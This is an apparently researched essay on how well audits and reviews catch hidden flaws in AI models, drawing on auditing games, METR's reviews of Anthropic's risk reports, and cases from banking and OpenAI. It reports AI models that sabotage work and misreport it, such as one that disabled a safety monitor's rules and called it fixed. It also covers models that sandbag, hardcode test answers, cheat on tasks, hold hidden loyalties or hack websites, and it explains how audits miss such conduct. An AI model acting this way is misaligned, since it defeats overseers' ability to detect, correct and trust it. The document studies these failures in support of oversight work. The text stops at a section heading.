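The new tool uses two copies of the model. One describes a piece of internal activity in English, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found that the tool described this as an example of "known reward model biases". The recipe alone would have given the agent little reason to think of reward models. The tool sometimes invents details,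 so its users look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means.

Internals can therefore replace some of the missing training data. But more training data could also make the agents do worse, because they needed some idea of where to look. Agents that could search only the documents from the first stage of training did better than agents that could search everything. The full records also contained the answer, but agents with access to them assumed that the flaw came from the later stages and mostly looked there. Agents with only the first stage often searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost at once.

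### Fifty-six models with planted flaws

Testing tools on a single model can't show which ones work in general. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right, which is a generous standard.

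| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second AI that wrote varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI that set up conversations in which the model had to write the user's part | 53.2% |
| Summaries and records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

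The two best tools in the table don't require access to the model's internals. Tools that do require it helped with the easiest group of models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With models that had stronger training against confessing, they lowered the rate by three or four points. The honesty tool often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time investigating these false confessions.

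Sometimes the agents had the evidence and didn't understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A tool for reading the model's internals found activity related to programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became increasingly excitable over the course of a conversation. The agents read summaries that described exactly this and mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one. A reviewer who has never built a model would probably have the same trouble interpreting data from a model's internals.

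### Anthropic tests its own audit

Anthropic audits its models before release for signs that they might act against the company. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of that audit on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work, though not to hide it, and the other two were harmless. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who does a similar job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

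He judged all five models correctly, which someone guessing by coin toss would do about once in 32 tries. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models. Some of the evidence was blatant. One model, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, disabled the monitor's detection rules and reported that it was fixed.

The agent alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It correctly flagged almost all the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but left this out of its overall reports on the other two, whose average scores looked no worse than those of the harmless models. All five variants misbehaved more than the models Anthropic sells, so a few serious cases were probably hard to notice among many minor ones. Bowman found them by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

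He had trouble with the harmless models too. One of them had written a false and misleading report while acting as a monitor, and in a real audit he would have had to investigate it. He also missed some evidence, including a prompt that led one saboteur to state its plan.

The agent had access to every conversation and Bowman read only some, so his advantage was in judging which ones mattered. A less experienced reviewer might have recognised the disabled monitor as sabotage once she saw it, but the test had only one human auditor, so it doesn't show whether she would have found it in two hours.

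### Models that hide what they can do

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, is harder to catch. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which three or four investigators received five models and their scores on tests of reasoning, science, programming and hacking. Two of the models were sandbagging. The other three were not, but two of those had distracting habits, such as switching between Greek, Chinese and Arabic.

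In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours and could read the five models' internals but not train them. It classified one model correctly. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three harmless models, and it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was sandbagging. In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the 2.5 that coin tosses would average.

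A tool that reads a model's internal activity for signs of deception had correctly pointed to one of the sandbagging models, but it had also raised false alarms, so the team didn't rely on it. Training was more useful. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, a sandbagging model showed its full ability on that test, which is how the team caught Cedar. The team ran out of time before it could try this on the hacking test, the only one where the second model was holding back.

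The training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues still recommend that developers use it to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. A reviewer who does this can measure what the model can do without settling whether it was sandbagging. But she needs permission to train the model, and either the skill to do it or a colleague who has it.

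This evidence comes from one team, working against colleagues who had trained the models specifically to fool it. Taylor et al. think a model that began sandbagging by itself could be easier to catch, or harder if it adapted to the tests.

### Rare flaws and false alarms

Anthropic has cited the hidden-motive game as evidence that its audits work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) objected that this evidence was weaker than Anthropic suggested. METR was not surprised that auditors, especially those with the training data, could catch behaviour that was so broad, common, surprising and easy to trigger. The games provided little evidence about what METR wanted to know, which was whether Anthropic would catch rarer or more sophisticated misbehaviour.

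The objection is sound because, as in red teaming, a clean result is weak evidence that a system has no rare flaws. An audit of 2,100 random conversations has an 81% chance of missing a flaw that appears in one conversation out of 10,000. Auditors do better when they can guess what triggers the flaw, but even knowing the trigger may not be enough. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), a later experiment, tested five fixed methods of questioning models that had a narrow hidden loyalty. None detected the loyalty, even when the auditors knew the circumstances that triggered it. Detection rose modestly once they also knew whom the model favoured.

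Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, largely agree with their reviewers but don't endorse every concern. In their 2025 work on auditing agents, Anthropic's researchers had already warned that planted behaviours might not resemble those of real models. One of their agents found seven of ten planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious conversations that a person then had to read. Another agent built tests for behaviours that researchers had named in advance. These tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

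Treutlein and colleagues accept that sabotage disguised as honest mistakes would be much harder to catch. An auditor would have to compare average performance over many tasks, which they haven't seen their agents do well. Their audit partly answers the concern about rare sabotage, because it exposed even models that committed blatant sabotage in less than 1% of the ordinary coding work the researchers sampled. This result didn't persuade METR that the audit was sensitive enough. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raised evaluation awareness again and listed some minor misbehaviour that the audit of a newer model had missed.

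A more sensitive audit may also flag more models that have no hidden flaw. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor read replies from an ordinary model without knowing that it had no planted quirk. With two of the prompts used, the auditor correctly concluded that nothing was hidden in only 49% and 53% of tries. Suppose one of a company's 20 models has a hidden flaw. An audit that always caught the flaw but had this rate of false alarms would also flag nine or ten of the other 19. Most of the false alarms would probably be vague, harmless-sounding goals, but someone would have to know enough to dismiss them.

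### What each kind of access buys

These results, along with METR's experience as a reviewer, suggest what a less expert reviewer could gain from four kinds of access:

- Training data can show where a flaw came from, and a reviewer can search it by keyword without much technical skill. It is less useful when the harmful data is extremely rare or when no particular data caused the flaw, and Anthropic warns that both could happen in practice.
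- Model internals can suggest a cause that nobody had considered. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The new tool suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led researchers to faulty training examples, in which the questions were in English but the answers were still in a foreign language. The reviewer needs a specialist to run such a tool and to check what it finds.
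- Raw reasoning can expose a bad motive behind good behaviour. One of the saboteurs in Anthropic's test correctly refused an employee's unauthorised request, but its written reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging the company. Almost anyone could understand that. METR warns, however, that a model might pursue a bad goal without ever writing it down.
- Staff can answer questions that the documents don't, and may discover that they were wrong. METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, since this could teach it to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that it might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also interviewed one employee, who hadn't seen the company's answers, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

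The last example is probably the most useful for an internal reviewer, because asking takes almost no effort. But METR already knew that pressure on written reasoning mattered.

### Four levels of access

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies. At higher levels the auditors see more and rely less on what the company says. The paper's cost estimates are very rough.

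| Level | Main access | Time and cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Several versions of a model, its written reasoning, some internal information, a few key staff | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that are hard to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Samples of training data and test records, full safety cases, staff from several departments | Months; $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
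| 3: high | The internals of all models, all training data, relevant internal messages, any relevant employee | Several years; several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring |
| 4: very high | Tamper-evident records of computing, inspections at short notice | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

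Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They don't think the upper two levels are feasible yet.

The auditing games suggest that auditors with only the first level of access would miss a lot. This level includes raw reasoning, which helps when a model writes down its intentions. But the agents that had to find the hidden motive without training data mostly failed, even when they could read the model's internals. The second level adds samples of the training data. If only five documents could explain a flaw, a random 1% sample would contain none of them about 95% of the time. Full access at the third level solves that problem, but auditors then have to know what to search for.

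The second level also expects auditors to investigate sandbagging with some access to internals. The team at the UK AI Security Institute had the complete models and 240 person-hours and still got three of the five wrong. Lack of time was part of that team's trouble, and an audit lasting several months would allow more. An audit plan should probably also include permission to train the model. Brundage and colleagues mention this as a form of deeper access but don't list it as a requirement for the second level.

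The proposal is for outsiders, and much of its cost and delay comes from protecting the company's secrets. An employee could get some of the third level's access in an afternoon if her managers agreed, and she could use the table as a list of what to ask for. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count it against a company when it refuses access without a good reason, and an internal reviewer could treat a refusal from the builders as she would a missing test.

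## Do reviewers find the flaws in real risk reports?

At the end of an auditing game, the organisers reveal the flaw they planted, which shows whether the reviewers found it. Nobody has a list of the flaws in a real risk report, so when a reviewer accepts one, either the report is sound or she has missed something. We therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the objections reviewers raised, the ones the company conceded, and the mistakes that came out later. Most of this evidence concerns Anthropic, which has published reports together with reviews of them, but outside reviewers also found important gaps in a Google DeepMind safety case about scheming.

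### Two reviews of the pilot report

In its pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic (2025) put the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4 at "very low, but not completely negligible". The company ruled out nine routes to catastrophe one by one and also made three general claims about the model. Opus 4 was unreliable on very complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks. And it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

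Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed the report for Anthropic's stress-testing team, whose job is to attack the company's safety work. They had developers' skills and the same information as the report's writers, so they are about as close to ideal internal reviewers as any in the public record. According to Bowman, who led the writing, the team checked the facts, analyzed many of the results itself and wrote a critique. It disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

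METR reviewed the same report from outside, with no financial tie to the company, and also accepted its conclusion. Bowman and colleagues write that both teams still doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Several rounds of revision with the two teams led Anthropic to change its list of threats substantially and to adjust its training to make a model's written reasoning easier to trust.

It is harder to tell which team found which flaw. METR received a draft of the internal review soon after starting, so an objection that appears in both reviews may have come from only one team. METR also had the unredacted report, samples from the company's tests of the model's behaviour, and permission to talk to Apollo Research, a safety organisation that had tested an early version of Opus 4. The one clear case is the training pressure on the model's written reasoning, which became known only because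 METR asked.

### The assurance checklist

METR couldn't inspect the training itself. Instead it wrote down ten things that it would have to assume for its assessment to hold, and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one with a short explanation. It had done something similar with OpenAI for GPT-5. These are five of the ten, with the reason each one matters:

| Anthropic had to confirm that | If this were false |
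|---|---|
| Nobody had trained the model in a way meant to reduce a dangerous ability silently | Low test scores might hide an ability that someone could bring back |
| The model did not do unusually large amounts of computation between visible words | It might work out a plan without writing any of it down |
| Training had not penalised written reasoning about deception or other misbehaviour | Innocent-looking reasoning would be weak evidence of innocence |
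| Nobody had seen the model perform badly on purpose at any point in training | Its test results might understate what it could do |
| METR had enough access to match the model's best performance inside the company | METR's own tests might understate it too |

A reviewer needs to know AI training well to write such a list, but can use one with much less knowledge, by sending it to the developers and seeing which items they hesitate over. METR also asked Anthropic to make the answers available to its own employees, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

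To help METR check the answers, Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had done only one interview by the time it published. One interview is a very small check on ten answers, most of which depend on what different teams did.

After reading the answers, METR asked for more detail on five subjects. Anthropic supplied evidence about the accuracy of its monitors and about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model. It explained how it had estimated the growth in computing power behind Opus 4, though METR couldn't verify the figures. It also said that nobody had reported a sabotage-related breach of its scaling policy.

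On the remaining subject, the pressure on the model's reasoning, METR's follow-up led Anthropic to withdraw the word "negligible". People inside the company had misunderstood each other, and neither the report's writers nor the internal reviewers had cleared this up before METR asked.

In the final report, Anthropic acknowledged that training had applied "some optimization pressure" that probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning, and said it had moved away from this practice in newer models. But in August 2026 the company disclosed that it had again accidentally let written reasoning affect how answers were scored in training. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's estimates that the problem affected 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and 5.1% for an earlier model,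 Mythos Preview. Anthropic had believed that it had removed almost all such leaks, but then kept finding more.

So a checklist collects a company's honest mistakes along with what it knows. An internal reviewer could improve on METR's version by asking what check supports each answer, such as a search of the training code, and who ran it. Deliberate deception is another problem. METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's claims on good faith, and that its methods would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review.

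### What METR still disputed

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Since some of those 12 were new, Anthropic had dealt with more than half of the original 23, by changing the report or answering METR directly. METR calls an issue significant if it creates real uncertainty about a claim without affecting the report's main conclusion. It found no critical issues, which are those that probably do affect that conclusion.

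One of the three significant issues followed from the corrected answer about training. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could hardly keep a bad motive secret, because it would have to plan the concealment without writing anything down. METR replied that concealment might not need a plan. If training punishes a model for mentioning bad motives, the model may learn not to mention them without ever deciding to hide them.

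METR made a similar point about evaluation awareness. Anthropic thought its behavioural tests were fairly safe from it because Opus 4 was poor at complicated hidden reasoning. But a model may be able to recognise a test without reasoning, in which case that weakness would not protect the tests.

The last significant issue was a gap in the argument. Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of the harmful act for some of the nine routes, including sabotaging safety research and tampering with the training data of future models. METR pointed out that current models could conceivably manage such sabotage if the company took no precautions. An employee who had never trained a model could also have asked how hard the sabotage would be with the company's current precautions.

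### Claude Opus 4.6

The pilot review took about ten weeks, while the review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 took three. METR received that report on February 11, 2026, and sent its finished review to Anthropic for clearance on March 4. During the review, it asked for clarification on more than two dozen points and raised 8 significant and 15 minor issues. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped 2 of the significant issues and 6 of the minor ones. METR (2026) still recommends reading its review of the unrevised version, which shows the report as METR first received it. A company that keeps only the final text of its internal reviews loses that information.

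This time METR had its own evidence. While measuring how long a task the models could complete, it found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for the previous model, Opus 4.5. METR warns that this comparison is rough because it didn't check the two models in the same way. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of attempts. The cheating was mild, and METR didn't think it pointed to a dangerous hidden goal, but it worried that if Anthropic's behavioural tests had missed this, they might have missed something worse.

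Anthropic had also claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from those tests. METR marked its view of that claim as "uncertain", which is a serious doubt because the claim was one of the report's four main supports. METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low.

Part of the reason was that the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and METR wrote that it would have been less confident otherwise. An outside reviewer who arrives after the launch can reasonably use that evidence, but an internal reviewer deciding whether to approve a launch doesn't have it yet. She would have had to rely on the report, whose argument METR found weak in several places.

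METR's questions also revealed an error that made the model look more capable than it was. Opus 4.6 had done better than earlier models in a test of whether it could complete a suspicious side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more likely to expect undiscovered mistakes in the report's other experiments. When developers withdraw a number, an internal reviewer should probably also trust their other results slightly less, even if the correction makes the model look less dangerous.

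These reviews were not fully independent. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from them and, during the trial period, could veto their publication. Very little changed as a result. METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how the two models' training differed. METR wants to limit Anthropic to redactions in future.

### Sixteen people and a missing answer

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 had a section on whether its models could automate scientific research, especially AI research. Most of the company's tests had become too easy to be informative, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. According to the report, none of the 16 believed that the model met the threshold.

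Anthropic gave METR the questionnaire, which had obvious problems. The most important one in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, even though a 40% chance would not justify calling the risk very low.

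The survey's wording was biased in the same direction. Its opening line described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling the danger threshold in or out. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Even with perfect wording, 16 people would be a very small sample. If the company had picked them at random and all had said no, up to about 17% of its staff might still have said yes.

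At first, three of them had called it likely that the model could replace a junior researcher, and two had thought it already could. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR objected that people may feel pressure to give the reassuring answer in a conversation, especially when the company follows up only with those who gave the alarming one. METR then learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question a second time. Anthropic had counted this person as a no because they were "clearly answering something different".

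METR had already seen the survey's results in February, when it reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, and had raised the possible pressure as a minor issue. It learned about the missing answer only after getting details of the follow-ups. Those details also made it less worried about pressure, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

METR also criticised Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had looked for full automation of AI research, but progress could speed up dangerously before that, for example if AI ran and analysed every experiment while people only chose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be automated before research in other dangerous fields, such as biology. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

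METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research. Without that outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information and might have rated some of the issues critical. METR didn't review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic later found that it had overlooked a serious gap in its safeguards.

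### Claude reviews a report about Claude

Anthropic asked one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, to review a draft of its next risk report, published on August 14. The company gave the model access to internal chat channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily hid anything the company knew. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the model took 24 minutes.

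Claude began by disclosing its conflict of interest as a Claude model assessing Anthropic's account of Claude models. It found the text candid and largely faithful but called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some of the company's tests had leaked into the training data. It also objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident, one of the most informative about the model's behaviour, when it could have published a less detailed account.

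Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from very low to low, which it attributes to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. In its review, Claude also disclosed that senior people had argued on both sides of that decision, which readers couldn't have learned from the report's conclusion. Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair but published the report without addressing the first two in more detail, which it said would have been worth doing if it had had more time.

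A model can compare a draft with thousands of internal messages far faster than a person can. This tedious work takes access and patience more than deep insight, and Claude seems to have had wider access to internal records than METR did. METR depended on asking the right people the right questions, while Claude could look for contradictions that nobody had thought to ask about.

But The Next Web describes only what Claude found, and nobody has published a count of what it missed. Claude could find only what someone had written down, and admitting its conflict of interest didn't remove the conflict. Anthropic could test such a reviewer by giving a model the draft of the pilot report and the records from that summer, then checking whether it found the training pressure. The model's training data would have to exclude METR's review, which reveals the answer.

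### A shorter review for a model nobody will buy

The August report also covered Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and intended only for use inside Anthropic. Anthropic formally reviewed the model before its staff could use it widely. According to Mowshowitz, this review was much shorter than the one before a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among the main people involved. Most or all of the evidence came from earlier versions of the model. As a precaution, Anthropic first let the model run only in places with better controls.

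Mowshowitz welcomes the review but suggests that the main review should perhaps come at this stage, since internal use may be the greatest danger. METR's experience supports this. It accepted two weak arguments partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 without serious trouble. A model that never leaves the company has no such public record, so reviewers have to rely more on the written argument, and in this case they had less time to examine it.

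### What an outsider can find in 186 pages

Mowshowitz read the August report without special access and found several inconsistencies. Anthropic argued that even if a model were misaligned in a broad range of situations without anyone knowing, the company was "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting harm. He replied that if nobody had detected the problem, the company was unlikely to have taken steps against it. He also noticed that one claim in the report rated the risk from deliberately planted misalignment as low, while the conclusion suggested that the evidence probably still supported an overall rating of very low. These ratings conflict because the overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its sources.

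Mowshowitz also compared the company's assurances with its record. Anthropic argued that its monitoring would probably reveal a seriously misbehaving model. But by his account, its models had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 test runs, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. The company noticed only when it reviewed old tests after the OpenAI incident.

The report also described deliberate poisoning of training data as difficult. Later in the report, Anthropic disclosed that it had again accidentally trained models on transcripts in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims. Filters meant to exclude these transcripts had been misconfigured for several generations of models. In the spring, METR had questioned a sentence in the Opus 4.6 report claiming that it would be hard for poisoned data to compete with ordinary training. METR called the reasoning unexplained,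 rated the issue minor and dropped it when Anthropic revised the text. The accident shows that unwanted data could get into training more easily than the company had thought, though it doesn't prove that the sentence was false, since nobody had planted the transcripts to do harm.

Unlike METR, Mowshowitz disagreed with the overall conclusion and leaned towards rating the risk as medium. Anthropic's arguments had made him slightly less confident than before, because he had expected better ones and assumed these were the best it had. METR had seen private evidence that might have reassured him, but he had no working relationship with the company to protect and didn't need its permission to publish. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report with deeper access, but didn't.

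### Which flaws took a builder's knowledge

Reviewers needed quite different things to make their objections. These examples come from METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report:

| What it took | Objection |
|---|---|
| Careful reading | The pilot report's argument held only if no other large AI developer was using Claude widely, perhaps with weaker safeguards. The new report left this condition out. |
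| Careful reading | Anthropic never stated how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals. |
| Facts from inside | An automated check for training tasks that reward seeking power had failed to run on 4% of them. |
| A builder's knowledge | Anthropic expected its finding of limited hidden reasoning in mathematics to hold elsewhere. METR thought hidden reasoning would help a model more when it was deciding whether to cheat. |
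| A builder's knowledge | Anthropic relied on people or monitors noticing suspicious messages between copies of a model. Text that looks harmless to a person might still change how a model behaves. |
| Separate tests | Opus 4.6 seemed to cheat more often than its predecessor. |

Of the 12 issues left in METR's review of the pilot report, a careful reader with little technical training could probably have raised about 8. She could have noticed that Anthropic didn't define a "complex" task or rank its evidence by importance. She might also have seen that a model could have reasons to pretend to be weak. The other 4 required real knowledge of how developers train and test models. One was METR's suggestion that Opus 4 might complete hour-long programming tasks if a developer paid for a thousand attempts and took a vote among them.

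But counting the issues overstates how much careful reading achieved. METR rated 7 of those 8 issues minor, and finding 2 of the 3 significant issues took a builder's knowledge. A reader who notices an undefined term often can't tell whether the definition would change the result. In the review of the staff survey, though, careful reading was enough to find a significant flaw in the company's main evidence. Anyone who read the questionnaire, even without technical knowledge, could see that an answer of "less than 50%" didn't establish a very low risk.

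But she would have needed the questionnaire, because the report gave only the result. The worst factual errors in these cases (the training pressure, the uncounted answer and the faulty experiment) also couldn't be seen from the reports alone. METR found them by asking for details that the company already had or could check. An internal reviewer can do the same by asking for the material behind each summary, starting with the claims that the conclusion depends on.

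That method fails when the company does not know something is wrong. Anthropic found the misconfigured filters while investigating one model's strange behaviour, not during a review of a report. In March, METR had recommended that the company test its own checking systems by attacking them, including the monitoring of its coding agents and the scan of its training tasks. By August, a METR employee had attacked the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Reviewers who only read the report would have had to rely on its claim that the monitoring worked.

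## Do reviewers' objections change decisions?

METR's objections changed what Anthropic wrote about its models, but customers were already using those models. An internal reviewer hopes to change the decision itself. Past failures give some idea of whether reviewers more often lack authority or knowledge. In some, managers overruled an objection, and in others nobody foresaw the problem. Sometimes a company bypasses its reviewers, so nobody finds out what they would have said.

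### JPMorgan approves a risk model

In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Traders in London managed the portfolio for the Chief Investment Office, which invests the bank's spare deposits. A US Senate subcommittee and the bank's own task force investigated, and their reports in early 2013 describe the review of the portfolio's risk model in unusual detail.

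JPMorgan controlled its traders partly through value-at-risk, an estimate of the daily loss they should exceed on only about one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the portfolio helped push the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit of $125 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase in the limit, and the investment office expected a new model to bring the estimate down soon.

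The man who built that model had never built a value-at-risk model before. *The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013) quotes the task force's finding that the model ran on a series of spreadsheets "which had to be completed manually", by copying and pasting data from one to another. The bank's Model Review Group noticed this and a few other problems. It also accepted very limited back-testing, because the developer said he lacked the data for more. At the end of January, the group approved the model and told the office to automate the calculation. The bank went on using the model, although the office never automated it.

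Under the new model, the portfolio's reported risk fell from $132 million to $66 million. A better model can give a lower number, and the office thought the old one was too cautious. But the people asking for approval needed a lower number to keep trading, so reviewers had good reason to ask them for more evidence. The traders then kept buying, and according to the Senate subcommittee, the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion at the end of March.

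After the losses, the bank found a mistake in one of the formulas. To measure how far a rate had moved, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 104, the right answer is 4/102, or about 3.9%, but the spreadsheet would give 4/204, or about 2.0%. The mistake therefore made the market look half as volatile as it was. The task force couldn't tell how much this lowered the total, and the mistake may not have existed in January, so it doesn't necessarily explain the sudden fall. A validator who rebuilt the model from its documentation would have had a good chance of finding the mistake, provided she repeated the check while the model was in use.

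The bank had another warning in February, when a separate measure estimated that the portfolio would lose $6.3 billion in an extremely bad year. A risk manager in the investment office wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The final loss was close to the estimate, partly by luck, since the measure was not a forecast for 2012. But nobody should have dismissed a number that size without finding out where it came from.

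The task force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried because the office was over its limit, and that the pressure may have made them more willing to overlook flaws. Some of the office's own risk managers didn't feel independent enough to challenge its practices. Its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders were building the positions. In its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of slides from that July, JPMorgan admitted that the office's "judgment, execution and escalation" had been poor and that scrutiny had not kept up with the portfolio.

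Newspapers brought the trades to public attention in April, when they reported that a trader in London had taken positions large enough to move the market. In May the bank announced heavy losses and returned to the old model, which raised its average reported risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

Lack of knowledge was not the Model Review Group's main problem, since anyone who has used a spreadsheet knows that copying figures by hand leads to errors. The group also had the formal authority to refuse approval, but the traders' need for a lower number outweighed its doubts. An expiry date on the approval might have helped more than extra authority. If the approval had expired automatically after a month, the bank would have gone back to the old model in March, and the office would have had to either automate the calculation or explain to senior managers why it was over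 the limit again.

### OpenAI's testers feel that something is off

OpenAI had a similar but much vaguer warning in April 2025, when it was about to release an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. Besides flattering people, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

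OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company made the decision. Before each launch, experienced model designers spend a lot of time talking to the new model, which staff call "vibe checks". Some of the designers reported that this model "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing that risk for a while. Some of the designers were more worried about the change in tone and style.

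The update did well on most of OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, seemed to like it. A few people had a bad feeling about the update, but OpenAI weighed that against the good results and launched it.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call".

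It is easy to sympathise with whoever made the decision. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that a company in OpenAI's position has hundreds of signals to check before a release. It adds that odd models are common and that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with one. Testers may also start to imagine faults after spending days looking for them.

The positive test results were weaker evidence than they looked. The automated tests did not measure sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not made their work part of the launch process. The A/B test measured, among other things, how often users gave a thumbs-up. People tend to like a model that agrees with them, so a flattering model would likely do well in that test, and the good result did not resolve the testers' concerns. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down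 data as a reward in training this update, and it thinks this probably made the problem worse.

Testers' unease can justify delaying a launch even if it is usually mistaken. Suppose that one update in 20 has a serious flaw of this kind, and that the testers feel uneasy about 80% of the flawed updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would be uneasy about 40 flawed ones and 190 sound ones, so an update that made them uneasy would have a 17% chance of being seriously flawed. If users like flawed and sound updates equally, a good A/B result doesn't change that chance. Delaying would make sense whenever it would do less than about a sixth of the harm of a bad launch. A company can estimate the real percentages by recording its testers' doubts before each launch and checking later which ones were right.

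OpenAI changed several rules afterwards. Until then, only safety tests could block a launch, and these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. It used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. OpenAI now promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch, and to act on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models before launch.

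These changes give the testers more authority, and the sycophancy tests also give them a measurement to cite, which may matter more in practice. A tester who says that the model feels wrong has to persuade the others in a meeting. That probably won't be necessary if the tester can show that the model agrees with false statements twice as often as the last version did.

### Microsoft tests GPT-4 in India

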